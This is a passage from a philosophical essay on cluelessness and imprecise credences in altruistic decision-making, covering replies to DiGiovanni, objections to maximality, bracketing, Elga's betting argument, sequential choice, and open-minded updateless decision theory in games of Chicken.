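Greaves and MacAskill deny the empirical premise. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that any reasonable credal set contains a probability function on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. He replies that they underestimate how easily such efforts could backfire.

Neither side derives its limits on the set of probability functions from data. DiGiovanni's default is severe imprecision unless somebody can argue for tighter limits. This is uncomfortably close to the rule that a set must include everything the evidence allows, which would stop people from learning about coins. He avoids this result by letting general principles such as simplicity exclude far-fetched possibilities, including the deadly sandwich. Greaves and MacAskill therefore need principles that would exclude the functions on which AI control does harm. These functions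 are not far-fetched in the same way, because a company with better controls might well become complacent and release a more dangerous system. A reasonable set therefore probably contains some of them, which is enough to make one programme of research incomparable with doing nothing. Showing that every pair of actions is incomparable would take a separate argument for each kind of action.

### Best guesses

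The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, invited replies to DiGiovanni in the summer of 2026. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it received 76 essays and that the judges awarded several prizes but withheld the largest because no essay had changed their minds much. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with key parts of his argument, so their verdict is not independent.

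Michael Dickens, one of the entrants, defends acting on a best guess. He thinks the sandwich case differs less from the far-future case than DiGiovanni claims. He argues that whatever a person is unaware of lies outside her model, so she cannot show that it matters less for lunch than for the far future, but she still eats lunch. In his view, forecasting gets gradually harder from dice to elections to the far future, with no point at which best guesses become worthless. He adds that mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, so a person can have good reasons she cannot state.

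DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree, and he puts the threshold where a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Eating the sandwich is better on almost any way of filling them in, but the same isn't true of AI control. The comparison with mathematics also omits that mathematicians can trust their hunches partly because proofs later confirm many of them. Nobody has been able to check a hunch about the total value of the future.

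In *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), Ben West suggests that the altruist often has the relevant facts and has merely failed to combine them. A weak chess player may think a capture wins a pawn because he has not noticed that one of his pieces is pinned. A chess program can likewise misjudge a move because of positions it has not searched, but it can estimate how much a deeper search might change its evaluation and use that estimate to determine when to stop and move. The comparison is helpful for consequences a person could have worked out. But the programmers can test those estimates against deeper searches and finished games, and an altruist would need some comparable test before she could decide she had thought for long enough.

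Dickens also holds that unknown consequences cancel out in expectation, since nobody knows whether they are good or bad on balance. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing this is different from having equally strong reasons on each side.

### Deferring to a better-informed judge

Some philosophers object that incomparability conflicts with deference to people who know more. Caspar Hare raised a puzzle of this kind in 2010. Suppose an altruist can't compare two projects, and a fair coin decides which goes into box 1 and which into box 2. Someone then adds a small bonus to box 1. Each member of her set values the two boxes equally apart from the bonus, so maximality requires her to take box 1. But she knows that if she looked inside, she couldn't compare the boxes even with the bonus. She therefore prefers box 1 while knowing that a better-informed version of herself, with the same standards,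 would have no preference.

The conflict has the same source as dilation. Every member prefers box 1 before she looks, but the members disagree afterwards. DiGiovanni answers that principles of deference do not indicate which of the two projects has the better consequences, or why. This reply seems right but limited. The puzzle counts against incomparability, and someone could reasonably reject incomparability because of it, but they would still need some basis for ranking the projects.

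Another entrant objects that the normative premise demands too much deference. A beginner at chess can have a good reason to move a piece, such as protecting the king, without knowing what a grandmaster would play. But the premise requires only some reason to *expect* the ideal judge to agree, and the beginner has one, because grandmasters usually approve of protecting the king. The altruist, by contrast, has reasons to expect agreement and reasons to expect disagreement, and can't tell which are stronger.

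### Whether altruists must count everything

Nicholaos Jones, in an essay from the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), argues that the normative premise lacks motivation because impartiality need not mean considering all possible consequences. Two definitions of it don't mention them. On one, a judge is impartial if she is competent, diligent and free from bias. On the other, a comparison is impartial if it stays the same when people swap places, so that it doesn't matter who gets which benefit.

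The second definition supports DiGiovanni more than Jones allows. If an altruist counts a benefit to someone alive today and ignores the same benefit to someone born 500 years from now, her verdict will change when the two swap places. She can avoid this only by restricting the swaps to people alive now, or by saying that she leaves out the later person because she can't tell how the choice affects him.

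Marc Moffett accepts that a clueless altruist's choice may be arbitrary but denies that this makes it less altruistic. Someone who finds two actions exactly equal can toss a coin and still be trying to do good when she acts on the result. In his view, the same is true of someone who has used all the guidance she can reach, including a comparison of near-term effects, and still has to choose arbitrarily. This explains how a clueless altruist can act with a clear conscience, but the normative premise was about whether she has a reason to think that her action is better for the world. Moffett's account gives her such a reason only if near-term effects are evidence about total effects. He thinks they sometimes are. Education, for example, helps people to notice and correct their mistakes, so its early benefits may be unusually likely to last.

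### Pragmatic grounds for ignoring the unconceived

Toby Crisford proposes ignoring unawareness because taking it seriously gives no guidance on what to do. He imagines a gambler with no memories who has seen 99 red balls come out of a box of 100. If her prior treats every possible colouring of the balls as equally likely, the last ball is as likely to be blue as red, and she can learn nothing about it from the other 99. If her prior favours simple patterns, the last ball is almost certainly red. Crisford thinks she may act on the second prior, even if she sees no better evidence for it, because only that prior lets her learn.

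An altruist could similarly adopt a prior on which the total effects of two actions seldom differ by more than the difference between the best and worst that one person might experience. Speculative arguments about the far future would then hardly change her estimates, while good data on how many lives a malaria charity saves would change them greatly.

However, the gambler's position differs from the altruist's. Under the first prior, red and blue are exactly equally likely, so the gambler loses nothing by betting on red, and any chance that the second prior is right is a reason to do so. The altruist starts with incomparable actions, and a slight chance that one of them is better does not determine which to choose. DiGiovanni also asks what "ignoring" would involve. It could mean concentrating on near-term charity or weighing every speculative argument one can think of, and these lead to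 very different choices. Crisford's prior settles that question, but only by assuming that large effects on the future are rare, which is part of what was in dispute.

### Objections to maximality

Several entrants criticise maximality. Elliott Thornley, who won first prize, points out that maximality permits actions that are not best on any member of the set, like the doctor's milder treatment. Under standard assumptions, some lottery over the other actions beats such an action on every member, as in the doctor's case. So if altruists may randomise, total consequences sometimes justify a preference, and DiGiovanni's conclusion is too general. Thornley suggests ruling out these actions where one can identify them and choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one member.

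In comments that Aldred and Tremlett publish, Clifton calls the argument neat but doubts that it helps much. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice on one member of the set but terrible on another, on which it is best to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. He is reluctant to let such thin support override other moral views. He also wonders whether anyone can tell in practice which actions are best on at least one member of the set.

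Magnus Vinding objects that under maximality a single dissenting member can turn a clear preference into none at all. He would rather say that one action is preferable to another to some degree, and one of his measures is

(difference between the midpoints) / (sum of the half-widths)

If one project's expected value runs from −1 to 9 and another's from 0 to 2, the midpoints are 4 and 1 and the half-widths are 5 and 1. The first project is then preferable to degree (4 − 1)/(5 + 1) = 0.5. The degree exceeds 1 only when the intervals don't overlap.

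Clifton mainly worries that the ends of the intervals are too vague for this. If the first project could be as bad as −11, its midpoint would fall to −1, and the second project would become preferable to degree 2/11, or about 0.18. A formula that uses only the two ends of each interval is therefore sensitive to outliers, which was also Vinding's complaint about maximality. Mogensen questions whether degrees are an alternative to maximality at all, because maximality is an answer to the yes-or-no question of whether to prefer one action to another.

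### Bracketed choice

Bracketing is meant to recover some guidance without narrowing the sets. Roughly, the altruist ignores the consequences she is clueless about and bases her decision on the rest. This may favour charities with measurable near-term benefits, but the result depends on how she decides which consequences to ignore.

Suppose that choosing A over B would lower Ann's welfare by 1 unit, change Ben's by some unknown x between −10 and 10, and change Cat's by 5 − x. The altruist is clueless about Ben, and also about Cat, who could lose up to 5 or gain up to 15. But the altruist knows that Ben and Cat would gain 5 between them, so the total for all three people would rise by 4. On the top-down version of bracketing, she looks for the largest group whose total she can judge, which is all three, and chooses A. On the bottom-up version, she considers each person separately and counts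 only those she is not clueless about, which means only Ann, and chooses B.

In the original paper on bracketing, Kollin and colleagues rejected the bottom-up version. An entrant writing as "Impartial Partially" defends it, arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Ann has a complaint against A, and nobody has a definite complaint against B. This argument is appealing, but it requires the altruist to disregard her knowledge that Cat's gain more than makes up for any loss to Ben.

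Mogensen adds that the verdict can depend on how we pick people out. In one of the essay's cases, he says, we could use the name "Twiggy" for whoever would have a welfare of 20 if we chose B. A would then be certain to be worse for Twiggy, who would have a definite complaint against it.

DiGiovanni thinks the defence of the bottom-up version has some force, but he doubts that the best-motivated kinds of bracketing will guide action. A donation for malaria nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. If their interests count, the altruist must again weigh gains and losses whose balance she cannot judge.

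## Sequential choice and the move from acts to policies

A decision rule can recommend a sensible option at each choice and still lead someone to make a series of choices she would never have picked as a whole. This happens with maximality and, in a different way, with maxmin. One remedy is to choose a whole policy at the start and then follow it.

### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who is offered two bets in quick succession. The first is against a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false. The second is on H, and wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. She cares only about money, knows in advance that both offers are coming, and knows that her opinion about H will not change between them. If she takes both bets, she gains $5 whether or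 not H is true.

With a single credence h in H, she would value the bet against H at 15 − 25h and the bet on H at 25h − 10. She would want the bet against H if h is below 0.6 and the bet on H if h is above 0.4, so she would always want at least one of them. Suppose instead that her credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8.

| | Expected gain if H has probability 0.1 | Expected gain if H has probability 0.8 |
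|---|---|---|
| Take both bets | 5 | 5 |
| Take only the bet against H | 12.5 | −5 |
| Take only the bet on H | −7.5 | 10 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

Each bet, taken alone, is better than nothing on some members of her set and worse on others, so maximality lets her refuse it. If she applies the rule to each offer separately, she may refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this, and he concludes that rational credences are always precise, though he allows that the same evidence might permit several precise credences. The doctor has the same problem with her interval for C, from 0.05 to 0.3. She may refuse a bet that loses 8 if the patient has C and wins 2 otherwise, and then refuse one that wins 9 if he has C and loses 1 otherwise, although together they pay 1 whether or not he has C.

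The problem disappears if she compares whole policies. She learns nothing between the offers, so her policies are the four in the table. Taking both bets is worth 5 more than refusing both on every member, so maximality forbids refusing both. It permits the other three because each is best on some members: taking only the bet against H when the probability of H is below 0.4, taking both bets when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and taking only the bet on H when it is above 0.6.

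Other philosophers deny that refusing both bets is irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele reply that an argument like Elga's would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable. Someone torn between a seaside holiday and a mountain holiday might trade the seaside holiday and £10 for the mountain one, then later trade that for the seaside holiday alone. She has lost £10, but this doesn't prove that she could compare the holidays all along. The reply is a good defence of her opinions, but the loss still gives her a reason to want a better way of choosing.

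### Looking ahead instead of committing

Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga's agent never gets to choose between the four policies. When the first bet is offered, she can only accept or refuse it. A principle against choosing dominated options would rule out "refuse both" if she could choose whole sequences, but she can't, and Chandler denies that rationality requires the ability to bind oneself to a later act.

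He has her predict her later choice instead. Suppose she follows maxmin. If she has taken the bet against H, adding the bet on H raises her lowest expected gain from −5 to 5, so she will add it. If she has refused the bet against H, the bet on H has a lowest expected gain of −7.5, so she will refuse it. Her first decision is therefore between gaining 5 and gaining 0, and she takes the bet. Chandler proves that a maxmin agent who looks ahead never refuses both bets, whatever her credence interval. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that maxmin escapes his argument.

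Chandler shows that an agent who follows maximality, E-admissibility or interval dominance may still refuse both bets even if she looks ahead. These rules can permit her to accept or refuse the second bet whatever she did with the first, so she has no basis for predicting her second choice. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, handles the two bets with a different rule, but also constructs a more elaborate sequence that is harder for people with imprecise credences to avoid.

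Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that an agent can foresee her own choices, even under maxmin. Someone who glimpses a jar of sweets and has to say whether it holds at least 150 may say yes, but she could easily have said no. Similarly, someone whose credence in rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 might or might not pay $0.45 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and she can't predict which she will do. Mahtani thinks this instability is typical of people with imprecise credences, so a reply that treats their choices as predictable misdescribes the people it is meant to defend.

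This is a strong objection to maxmin as a description of how people bet. It is weaker against someone who has decided to use maxmin as a rule, since she can work out what the rule will recommend. But the objection also favours policies over foresight, because an agent who can settle her later choice doesn't need to predict it. Mahtani herself notes that proposals based on plans or sequences can explain why someone whose bets are usually unstable would not refuse both of these bets.

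### A plan that maxmin reverses

Maxmin has its own problem when information arrives between choices. Ellsberg's urn, for example, holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow. Someone draws a marble and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, she wins 1. Otherwise, she bets on red or blue and wins 1 if she is right.

Since yellow wins either way, planning to bet on blue amounts to Ellsberg's bet on "not red", and planning to bet on red amounts to his bet on "not blue". Before the report, the blue plan is worth exactly 2/3. The red plan is worth 1 − b, where b is the probability of blue. Since 1 − b could be as low as 1/3, the blue plan is the maxmin choice.

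She then learns that the marble is not yellow. As before, her credence in red widens from exactly 1/3 to a range from 1/3 to 1, so her credence in blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red is now worth at least 1/3 and a bet on blue could be worth nothing, so she picks red under maxmin. Her plan has reversed because she has lost the protection that the prize for yellow gave her. Before she learned this, if the urn held few blue marbles, it held many yellow ones, and she would probably have won anyway.

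The reversal can cost her money. Suppose she starts with the red plan and can switch for a fee of 0.1, both before and after the report. She pays to switch to blue, since 2/3 − 0.1 is more than 1/3. If the marble isn't yellow, she pays again to switch back to red, so she ends up with her original plan and is 0.2 poorer. If the marble is yellow, she wastes only the first fee, so she loses money in both cases.

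### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists call an agent sophisticated if she foresees her later choices and picks the best plan she will actually carry out. A sophisticated agent refuses to pay for the first switch because she knows she would undo it. But she knows she can't carry out the blue plan, so the game is worth only 1/3 to her. If she could choose blue without hearing the report, the game would be worth 2/3, so she would pay up to 1/3 not to hear the report. Dilation gives the maxmin doctor a similar reason not to look at the painted coin.

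A resolute agent hears the report and bets on blue anyway, because that was her plan. Suppose the sophisticated agent pays 0.2 to avoid the report. Both agents then win if the marble is blue or yellow, and the resolute agent is 0.2 better off whatever colour the marble is. The resolute agent doesn't need to avoid information, because she can always choose a policy that ignores it.

Elga rejects this kind of resoluteness. His example is Sally, who cares only about money. In one case she refuses the bet against H and is then offered the bet on H. In another, she is offered only the bet on H. When she considers that bet, she has the same opinion about H and stands to win or lose the same amounts in both cases, so Elga cannot see how rationality could require her to accept it in one case and let her refuse it in the other. If breaking a plan upset her, she would have another reason not to break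 it, but by assumption it doesn't. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

This objection is much weaker against maximality than against maxmin. If the bet on H is optional for Sally, she can accept it because she planned to, without choosing anything that maximality forbids. More generally, if maximality permits a plan at the outset, it also permits continuing with that plan later. Suppose a rival plan differs only after a certain piece of news. At least one member of the set ranks the original plan at least as high as the rival. The two plans have the same outcome if the news doesn't come, so that member must also rank the original plan at least as high if it does (provided that every member gave the news some probability). A resolute agent who uses maximality therefore relies on her plan only to choose among options that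 her credences leave open.

A resolute agent who uses maxmin has to bet on blue even after the report that the marble isn't yellow, when the bet is a mistake by her own rule, because it could be worth 0 and a bet on red is worth at least 1/3. She can say that agents who keep their plans do better on the whole. That was a reason to adopt the plan, but it is less clear that it is a reason to carry out the plan once she has heard the report.

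### Sets of priors that keep plans stable

She could avoid the conflict by using only credal sets that never produce it. Epstein and Schneider (2003) identify these sets for maxmin in *Recursive multiple-priors*. When she updates each member by conditioning, her plans stay stable if and only if her set is rectangular. Roughly, a set is rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for the news with other members' opinions after each piece of news always gives a member of the set.

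The urn set is not rectangular. Under the prior with no yellow marbles, the marble is certain not to be yellow. Under the prior with no blue marbles, a marble that isn't yellow is certain to be red. Combining these two probabilities makes the marble certain to be red. The smallest rectangular set that contains all her priors lets the probability of red run from 1/9 to 1. The blue plan could then be worth nothing, while the red plan is still worth at least 1/3, so she chooses red both before and after the report. Her choices are now consistent, but the larger set no longer reflects the one firm fact she had about the urn, that exactly a third of the marbles are red.

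Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what she will learn and when. In the doctor's widest set, C runs from 0.05 to 0.3 and the ratio of A to B runs from 1 to 2, in every combination. This set is rectangular for a test that shows whether the patient has C, but not for a test that shows whether he has A. Combining the highest probability of A, 0.63, with the highest probability of C for a patient without A, 0.56, would make A nearly four times as probable as B, although the set allows a ratio of at most 2. Epstein and Schneider assume that information arrives in a fixed order, and they acknowledge that requiring stable plans may be limiting. Someone who has just thought of a hypothesis may not yet know which tests she will run.

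### Updating that depends on the plan

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) keeps the original set of priors and changes the updating rule. In the simplest version, the agent conditions only the priors that support her plan. If she planned to bet on blue, these are the priors on which blue is at least as probable as red, so b lies between 1/3 and 2/3. After she hears "not yellow", the probability of blue ranges from 1/2 to 2/3 and that of red from 1/3 to 1/2, and she still prefers blue.

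If yellow had paid nothing, she would have planned to bet on red, because red's probability is 1/3 and blue's could be 0. She would then keep the members on which *red* is at least as probable as blue. Her credences after the same report therefore depend on a prize she can no longer win.

A single compromise, with red and blue equally probable, can fail to serve in both cases, as Hanany and Klibanoff show by adding a third option. Suppose that, in the present example, she could also take a sure 0.6 if the marble isn't yellow. Her plans at the start would be the same, but she would now have to give blue a probability of at least 0.6 to stay with blue in one case, and red at least 0.6 to stay with red in the other. They also prove that no rule of this general kind can always preserve her whole ranking of the options. It can only guarantee that the plan she chose remains best. *Updating Ambiguity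 Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other decision rules, including minimax regret. Hill (2020) thinks that the conflict rests on a mistake and that a better definition of dynamic consistency would remove it.

Elga discusses a related proposal, on which a person's credal set narrows to fit whatever she has just done. She becomes confident that it will rain if she puts on a rain poncho, and that it won't if she puts on a suede jacket. But her choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather. Plan-dependent updating faces the same objection if the smaller set is supposed to be her opinion about the marble. She could use the smaller set only to make choices, but then she needs another set to represent what she believes.

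Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, keeps all the members and also keeps the value of what didn't happen. After a piece of news, each member retains its old probabilities for the possibilities that remain, without scaling them up to total 1. It also gets a constant, equal to what that member expected to win in the cases the news has ruled out. In the urn game, a member keeps 1/3 for red and b for blue, and its constant is 2/3 − b, because yellow would have paid 1. The two bets are then worth

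red: 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b

blue: b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3

These are the values the plans had before the report, so she stays with blue. (The full theory also rescales the results, which doesn't affect the ranking.) If yellow had paid nothing, the constant would be 0 and she would bet on red. This method cannot reverse a plan, because it repeats the original comparison each time news arrives. It also avoids the suspicious change of opinion, since no member drops out. But her choice between red and blue still depends on what she would have won from a yellow marble, even though she knows the marble isn't yellow, and anyone who found resolute choice mysterious will find this mysterious too.

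### Whether an agent with a policy is still imprecise

An agent who chooses a policy by her prior and then follows it avoids the sure losses and the reversals. She never refuses both of Elga's bets, and never pays to switch back and forth or to remain ignorant. However, she may then behave no differently from someone with a precise prior.

A policy is undominated if no other policy does at least as well in every possible state and better in some. The statistician Abraham Wald's complete-class theorem implies that every undominated policy maximises expected utility for some precise prior, if there are finitely many states and the agent may randomise. For example, each of the three undominated policies for Elga's bets is best for some credence in H. If the agent takes both bets, an observer can't distinguish her from someone who gives H a credence of 0.5.

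Elga makes a similar complaint about a rule that treats an interval from 0.1 to 0.8 as equivalent to its midpoint, 0.45. If the evidence is too poor to fix a credence, it should also be too poor to fix exact betting odds. But the complete-class theorem guarantees only that each undominated policy fits some prior. It doesn't fix any odds, or show that the agent had that prior or ought to have had it.

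The urn shows how far the resemblance goes. The blue plan fits any prior on which b is at least 1/3. If yellow pays nothing, the red plan fits any prior on which b is at most 1/3. An agent who treats the two games as separate problems can therefore have a strict preference in each that no single prior explains. Now suppose that a fair coin decides whether yellow pays, and that she chooses one policy for both cases. Betting on blue if yellow pays and on red if it doesn't gives her a probability of winning of

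(1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/2

on every member. No policy guarantees more, so maxmin permits this one. The only prior on which it is best is b = 1/3, and on that prior all her policies are equally good.

So the more situations a policy covers, the more the agent following it behaves like a precise agent. But the prior she seems to have depends on the prizes and on which games she might face, whereas a precise agent would keep the same prior whatever the prizes were. Her set of priors therefore still affects her choices under maxmin, though a precise agent could make the same choices.

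Imprecision makes less difference to choice under maximality. If an agent simply picks a policy that is best on one member of her set of credences, she acts exactly like someone who was free to choose among several precise credences, which Elga's view allows. She can still deny that her evidence supports that member over the others. For the doctor, who never had grounds for a single credence in C, an imprecise credence is a more honest account of her opinion, but it doesn't change her patient's treatment.

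These results also assume that the list of possibilities is complete. Elga's agent gains 5 "whatever happens" only if the bookmaker is honest. If he collects her losses but never pays her winnings, taking both bets loses her 10 whether or not H is true, and refusing both is the better policy. Suppose she first thinks of this possibility after taking the bet against H. Her plan was to take the bet on H as well, but she chose it using a prior that gave no weight to a dishonest bookmaker.

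## Updateless choice when a new hypothesis appears

Once Elga's agent thinks of the dishonest bookmaker, she could stick to her plan, or she could ask what she would have planned if she had considered him from the start. Updateless agents have to make this choice whenever they think of something new, and Macé and colleagues work through it for their game of Chicken. The second approach can fail to give an answer if the new hypothesis gets an interval of probabilities instead of a single number.

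### Chicken against a predictor

Alice plays against an opponent who moves first and can predict her policy perfectly. Each of them can dare or swerve. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare and crash. A policy of always daring gets her 0, because he foresees it and swerves, while a policy of swerving when he dares gets her −1.

Now suppose there is a probability p that her opponent dares whatever her policy is. Macé and colleagues call this type of opponent crazy, but he may be quite rational. He might, for example, have committed himself because of some view about fairness. Alice's two policies are then worth

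always dare: (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p

swerve if he dares: −1

so she should always dare if p is below 0.1 and otherwise be ready to swerve.

Here p is her prior probability, before she sees his move, that he is crazy. If she always dares and he dares anyway, he must be crazy, because a normal opponent would have swerved. An updateless Alice whose prior is 0.05 therefore drives into a crash she knows is coming. She accepts this because the same policy gets her a payoff of 0 against normal opponents, who are nineteen times as probable by her prior.

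### Closed-minded and open-minded updatelessness

Suppose Alice has never thought of the crazy type, an opponent who dares no matter what. She plans always to dare and expects her opponent to swerve. She thinks of the crazy type only after he dares.

If she is closed-minded, she ignores the discovery and keeps to her plan. This makes her consistent over time, but she will usually crash if most opponents are crazy. Keeping to the plan can also leave her without instructions, for example if she discovers that an action in it is impossible.

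If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had when she first became updateless, over all the hypotheses she has now. Of the policies that fit what she has already done, she follows the one that is best by that revised prior, without conditioning the prior on the dare. If the revised prior gives the crazy type a probability above 0.1, she swerves.

A normal opponent can take advantage of this by daring, because he foresees that she will then think of the crazy type and swerve. Against him, the open-minded Alice gets −1 and the closed-minded Alice gets 0. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable in this way if some opponent does best by making her aware of something, and the policies she then thinks best do worse against him than her earlier ones would have.

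They therefore define a second open-minded version, in which she revises her policy unless this would make her exploitable. In Chicken, she would then keep daring. But if her revised prior for the crazy type is 0.2, daring is worth −2 by that prior and swerving −1. Whenever p is above 0.1, no policy is both best by the revised prior and safe from exploitation.

Macé and colleagues prefer the first version, and the average payoffs support this preference. With p at 0.2, being ready to swerve leaves her 1 worse off against normal opponents and 9 better off against crazy ones, for an average gain of (0.2 × 9) − (0.8 × 1) = 1.

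One might object that opponents will now compete to influence what the agent thinks of, by behaving in ways she had not imagined. But she gives way only if she would have planned to do so had she thought of the possibility earlier, so an opponent who draws her attention to something can only make her follow a policy she now thinks she should have had all along. This defence requires a definite answer to what she should have planned.

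### A range for the crazy type

Macé and colleagues give Alice a single prior and don't extend their game to credal sets, though Clifton has defended indeterminate beliefs elsewhere, in work with DiGiovanni that *Should you go with your best guess?* draws on. To extend the game this way, suppose that the open-minded Alice can't defend any one value of p and admits every value from 0.05 to 0.3.

| | Expected utility at p = 0.05 | Expected utility at p = 0.3 | Greatest regret |
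|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | −0.5 | −3 | 2 |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Maximality permits both policies. Maxmin and minimax regret select swerving. Under the Hurwicz rule, daring has a value of −0.5 − 2.5α, where α is the weight on the worst case, so the rule selects daring only if α is below 0.2.

Under maximality, the defence of open-mindedness no longer works. Being ready to swerve gains the agent 2 on average if we use the member of her credal set that gives the crazy type a probability p of 0.3, but it loses her 0.5 if we use the member with p at 0.05. She therefore can't say whether the opponent who made her think of the crazy type has taught her something or tricked her.

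### Why a policy makes the indeterminacy worse

Alice's imprecision about p matters only because she is updateless. If she updated in the ordinary way, she would swerve after seeing her opponent dare, because swerving gets her −1 and daring gets her −10, whichever type he is. Swerving is therefore better on every member of her credal set.

This also limits how much a resolute agent who uses maximality can be reassured by Elga's case, where she never has to do anything that maximality forbids at the time. The argument for this assumed that two plans differing only after a certain piece of news have the same outcome if the news doesn't come. But in Chicken, her plan affects whether the news comes, because a normal opponent dares only if she would swerve. If she commits to always daring, she may have to do something that is worse on every member of her credal set.

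Nor can she wait for evidence to narrow her interval, because an updateless agent goes on judging policies by her prior. Evidence can help her only if her policy says how to respond to it. Suppose she will see a test result before she moves, which reads "crazy" for 90 per cent of crazy opponents and 10 per cent of normal ones, and a normal opponent can foresee the result. She could plan to swerve when he dares if the test reads "crazy", and to dare otherwise. This is worth

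(1 − p) × (−0.1) + p × (−1.9) = −0.1 − 1.8p

which runs from −0.19 to −0.64 and beats both simple policies on every member. Strong evidence that she can plan for therefore settles the matter. With a weaker test, which reads "crazy" for 60 per cent of crazy opponents and 40 per cent of normal ones, the corresponding policy is worth −0.4 − 4.2p. It is best on some members and not on others, so she now has three permissible policies instead of two. In the original game, the only news is the dare, which a normal opponent can send whenever it suits him.

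The way Alice breaks the tie also matters more than it did for the doctor. Maximality permitted the doctor to choose any of three treatments, and how she picked one had no effect on which disease the patient had. Alice's opponent, however, predicts what she will actually do and responds to it. He dares if she tends to swerve when undecided, and he swerves if she tends to dare. Saying that both policies are permissible therefore does not yet specify her policy. Macé and colleagues note that a fixed policy may be a more effective commitment if other agents find it easier to simulate. By the same reasoning, a tie-break that depends on her mood would be a poor commitment against an imperfect predictor.

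New hypotheses can also reopen a question she has settled. Suppose she assigns the crazy type a probability of 0.08 and so always dares. She then thinks of opponents who dare because they consider it unfair to give way, and admits any prior for them from 0.01 to 0.1. If she takes this probability from the old types in proportion to their priors, the total probability that the opponent will not swerve ranges from about 0.09 to 0.17. This range includes 0.1, so maximality again permits both policies.

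### Fixing one member

Alice could pick one member of her set at the start and act on it from then on. In *Credal Dilemmas*, Moss gives this approach some philosophical support by modelling the norms for people with imprecise credences on those for people in moral dilemmas. A person who faces two conflicting duties may act on either, and then has a reason not to keep switching between them. The idea suits updateless agents, though Moss was not writing about them, because an agent who identifies with one member has a definite policy that others can predict.

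However, Alice has no evidence for choosing 0.08 over 0.12, and the choice determines whether she crashes into crazy opponents. It also stops being sufficient when she thinks of opponents who care about fairness, because the prior she picked doesn't cover them. She would have to fix in advance a method for extending that prior to hypotheses she hasn't thought of yet.

The pressure to commit early makes this harder. In a game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins if the other notices in time, so each has a reason to commit before thinking of many possibilities. Even with precise priors, two updateless agents can both commit to driving straight and crash if they disagree about how likely each is to swerve. No general rule determines which later information their policies should respond to, because that depends on their priors. With credal sets, two agents can crash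 even if their sets are identical, because each may pick a prior from the set on which the other will probably swerve.

### Cautious rules

In Chicken, maxmin tells Alice to plan to swerve if her opponent dares, and she still prefers to swerve once he does. Maxmin can reverse an agent's preferences in other cases, which *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* explains by imagining a bookie who picks the distribution from the set that the agent must face. If the bookie knows different things when he picks, the game is different, and a plan that is right for one game can be wrong for the other. Alice's preference doesn't reverse because she loses 1 by swerving under every distribution in her set, both before and after the dare.

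But maxmin makes her very easy to exploit. Suppose she thinks of a far-fetched type of opponent who always dares, and she admits any prior from 0.001 to 0.11 for this type. Daring is then worth between −0.01 and −1.1, so under maxmin she swerves, even when a normal opponent dares in order to bring this type to mind. He needs only to make her think of a hypothesis whose upper probability exceeds 0.1. Newly conceived hypotheses often have high upper probabilities, because people have had little chance to collect evidence against them. A maxmin Alice could therefore lose most of the strategic advantage that made updatelessness attractive.

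Minimax regret does better in this example. The maximum regret is 0.1 for daring and 0.99 for swerving, so she dares. The rule also favored the more cautious option in the original range, where the possible loss from daring was larger. But thinking of a new policy can still change the rule's choice between two old ones, which is awkward for someone who expects to think of more policies.

### Learning which prior is right

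The AI researcher Abram Demski defends open-minded updatelessness for a different reason. He worries that an agent who never changes its prior may never learn (*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, 2024, where UDT stands for updateless decision theory). His example starts with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being who predicts perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid on tails. Under the prior, a policy of paying has an expected value of (0.5 × 10,000) − (0.5 × 100) = $4,950, so an updateless agent who sees tails pays.

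In Demski's version, Omega comes back every week and asks for payment on the same coin toss. The updateless agent keeps paying forever, for the benefit of a world in which the coin landed heads. Demski suspects that many readers will doubt this policy as the payments mount up. A broad prior makes the problem worse. If the prior gives enough weight to a world where lizards reward agents for updating in the ordinary way, an updateless agent will refuse Omega on Earth for the sake of rewards in the lizard world. But agents need broad priors to learn about unfamiliar worlds.

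Demski answers that people are uncertain which prior is correct, and should update on that question even if they are updateless about others. He imagines an AI whose designers have narrowed the right prior down to two candidates. If one would lead to catastrophe by the standards of the other, the designers would want the AI to find out which is right instead of sticking to a 50–50 mixture. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a co-author of the Chicken paper adds that they too meant an agent to revise its prior after reflecting on principles for setting priors, as well as after thinking of new possibilities.

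Demski does not use credal sets here, but his idea extends naturally to them. Alice could treat her range for p as an open question about which prior is right. If reliable records showed that only 2 of the last 100 opponents were crazy, she could then discard the priors with p near 0.3, and would probably go back to daring. She would remain updateless about her current opponent's move.

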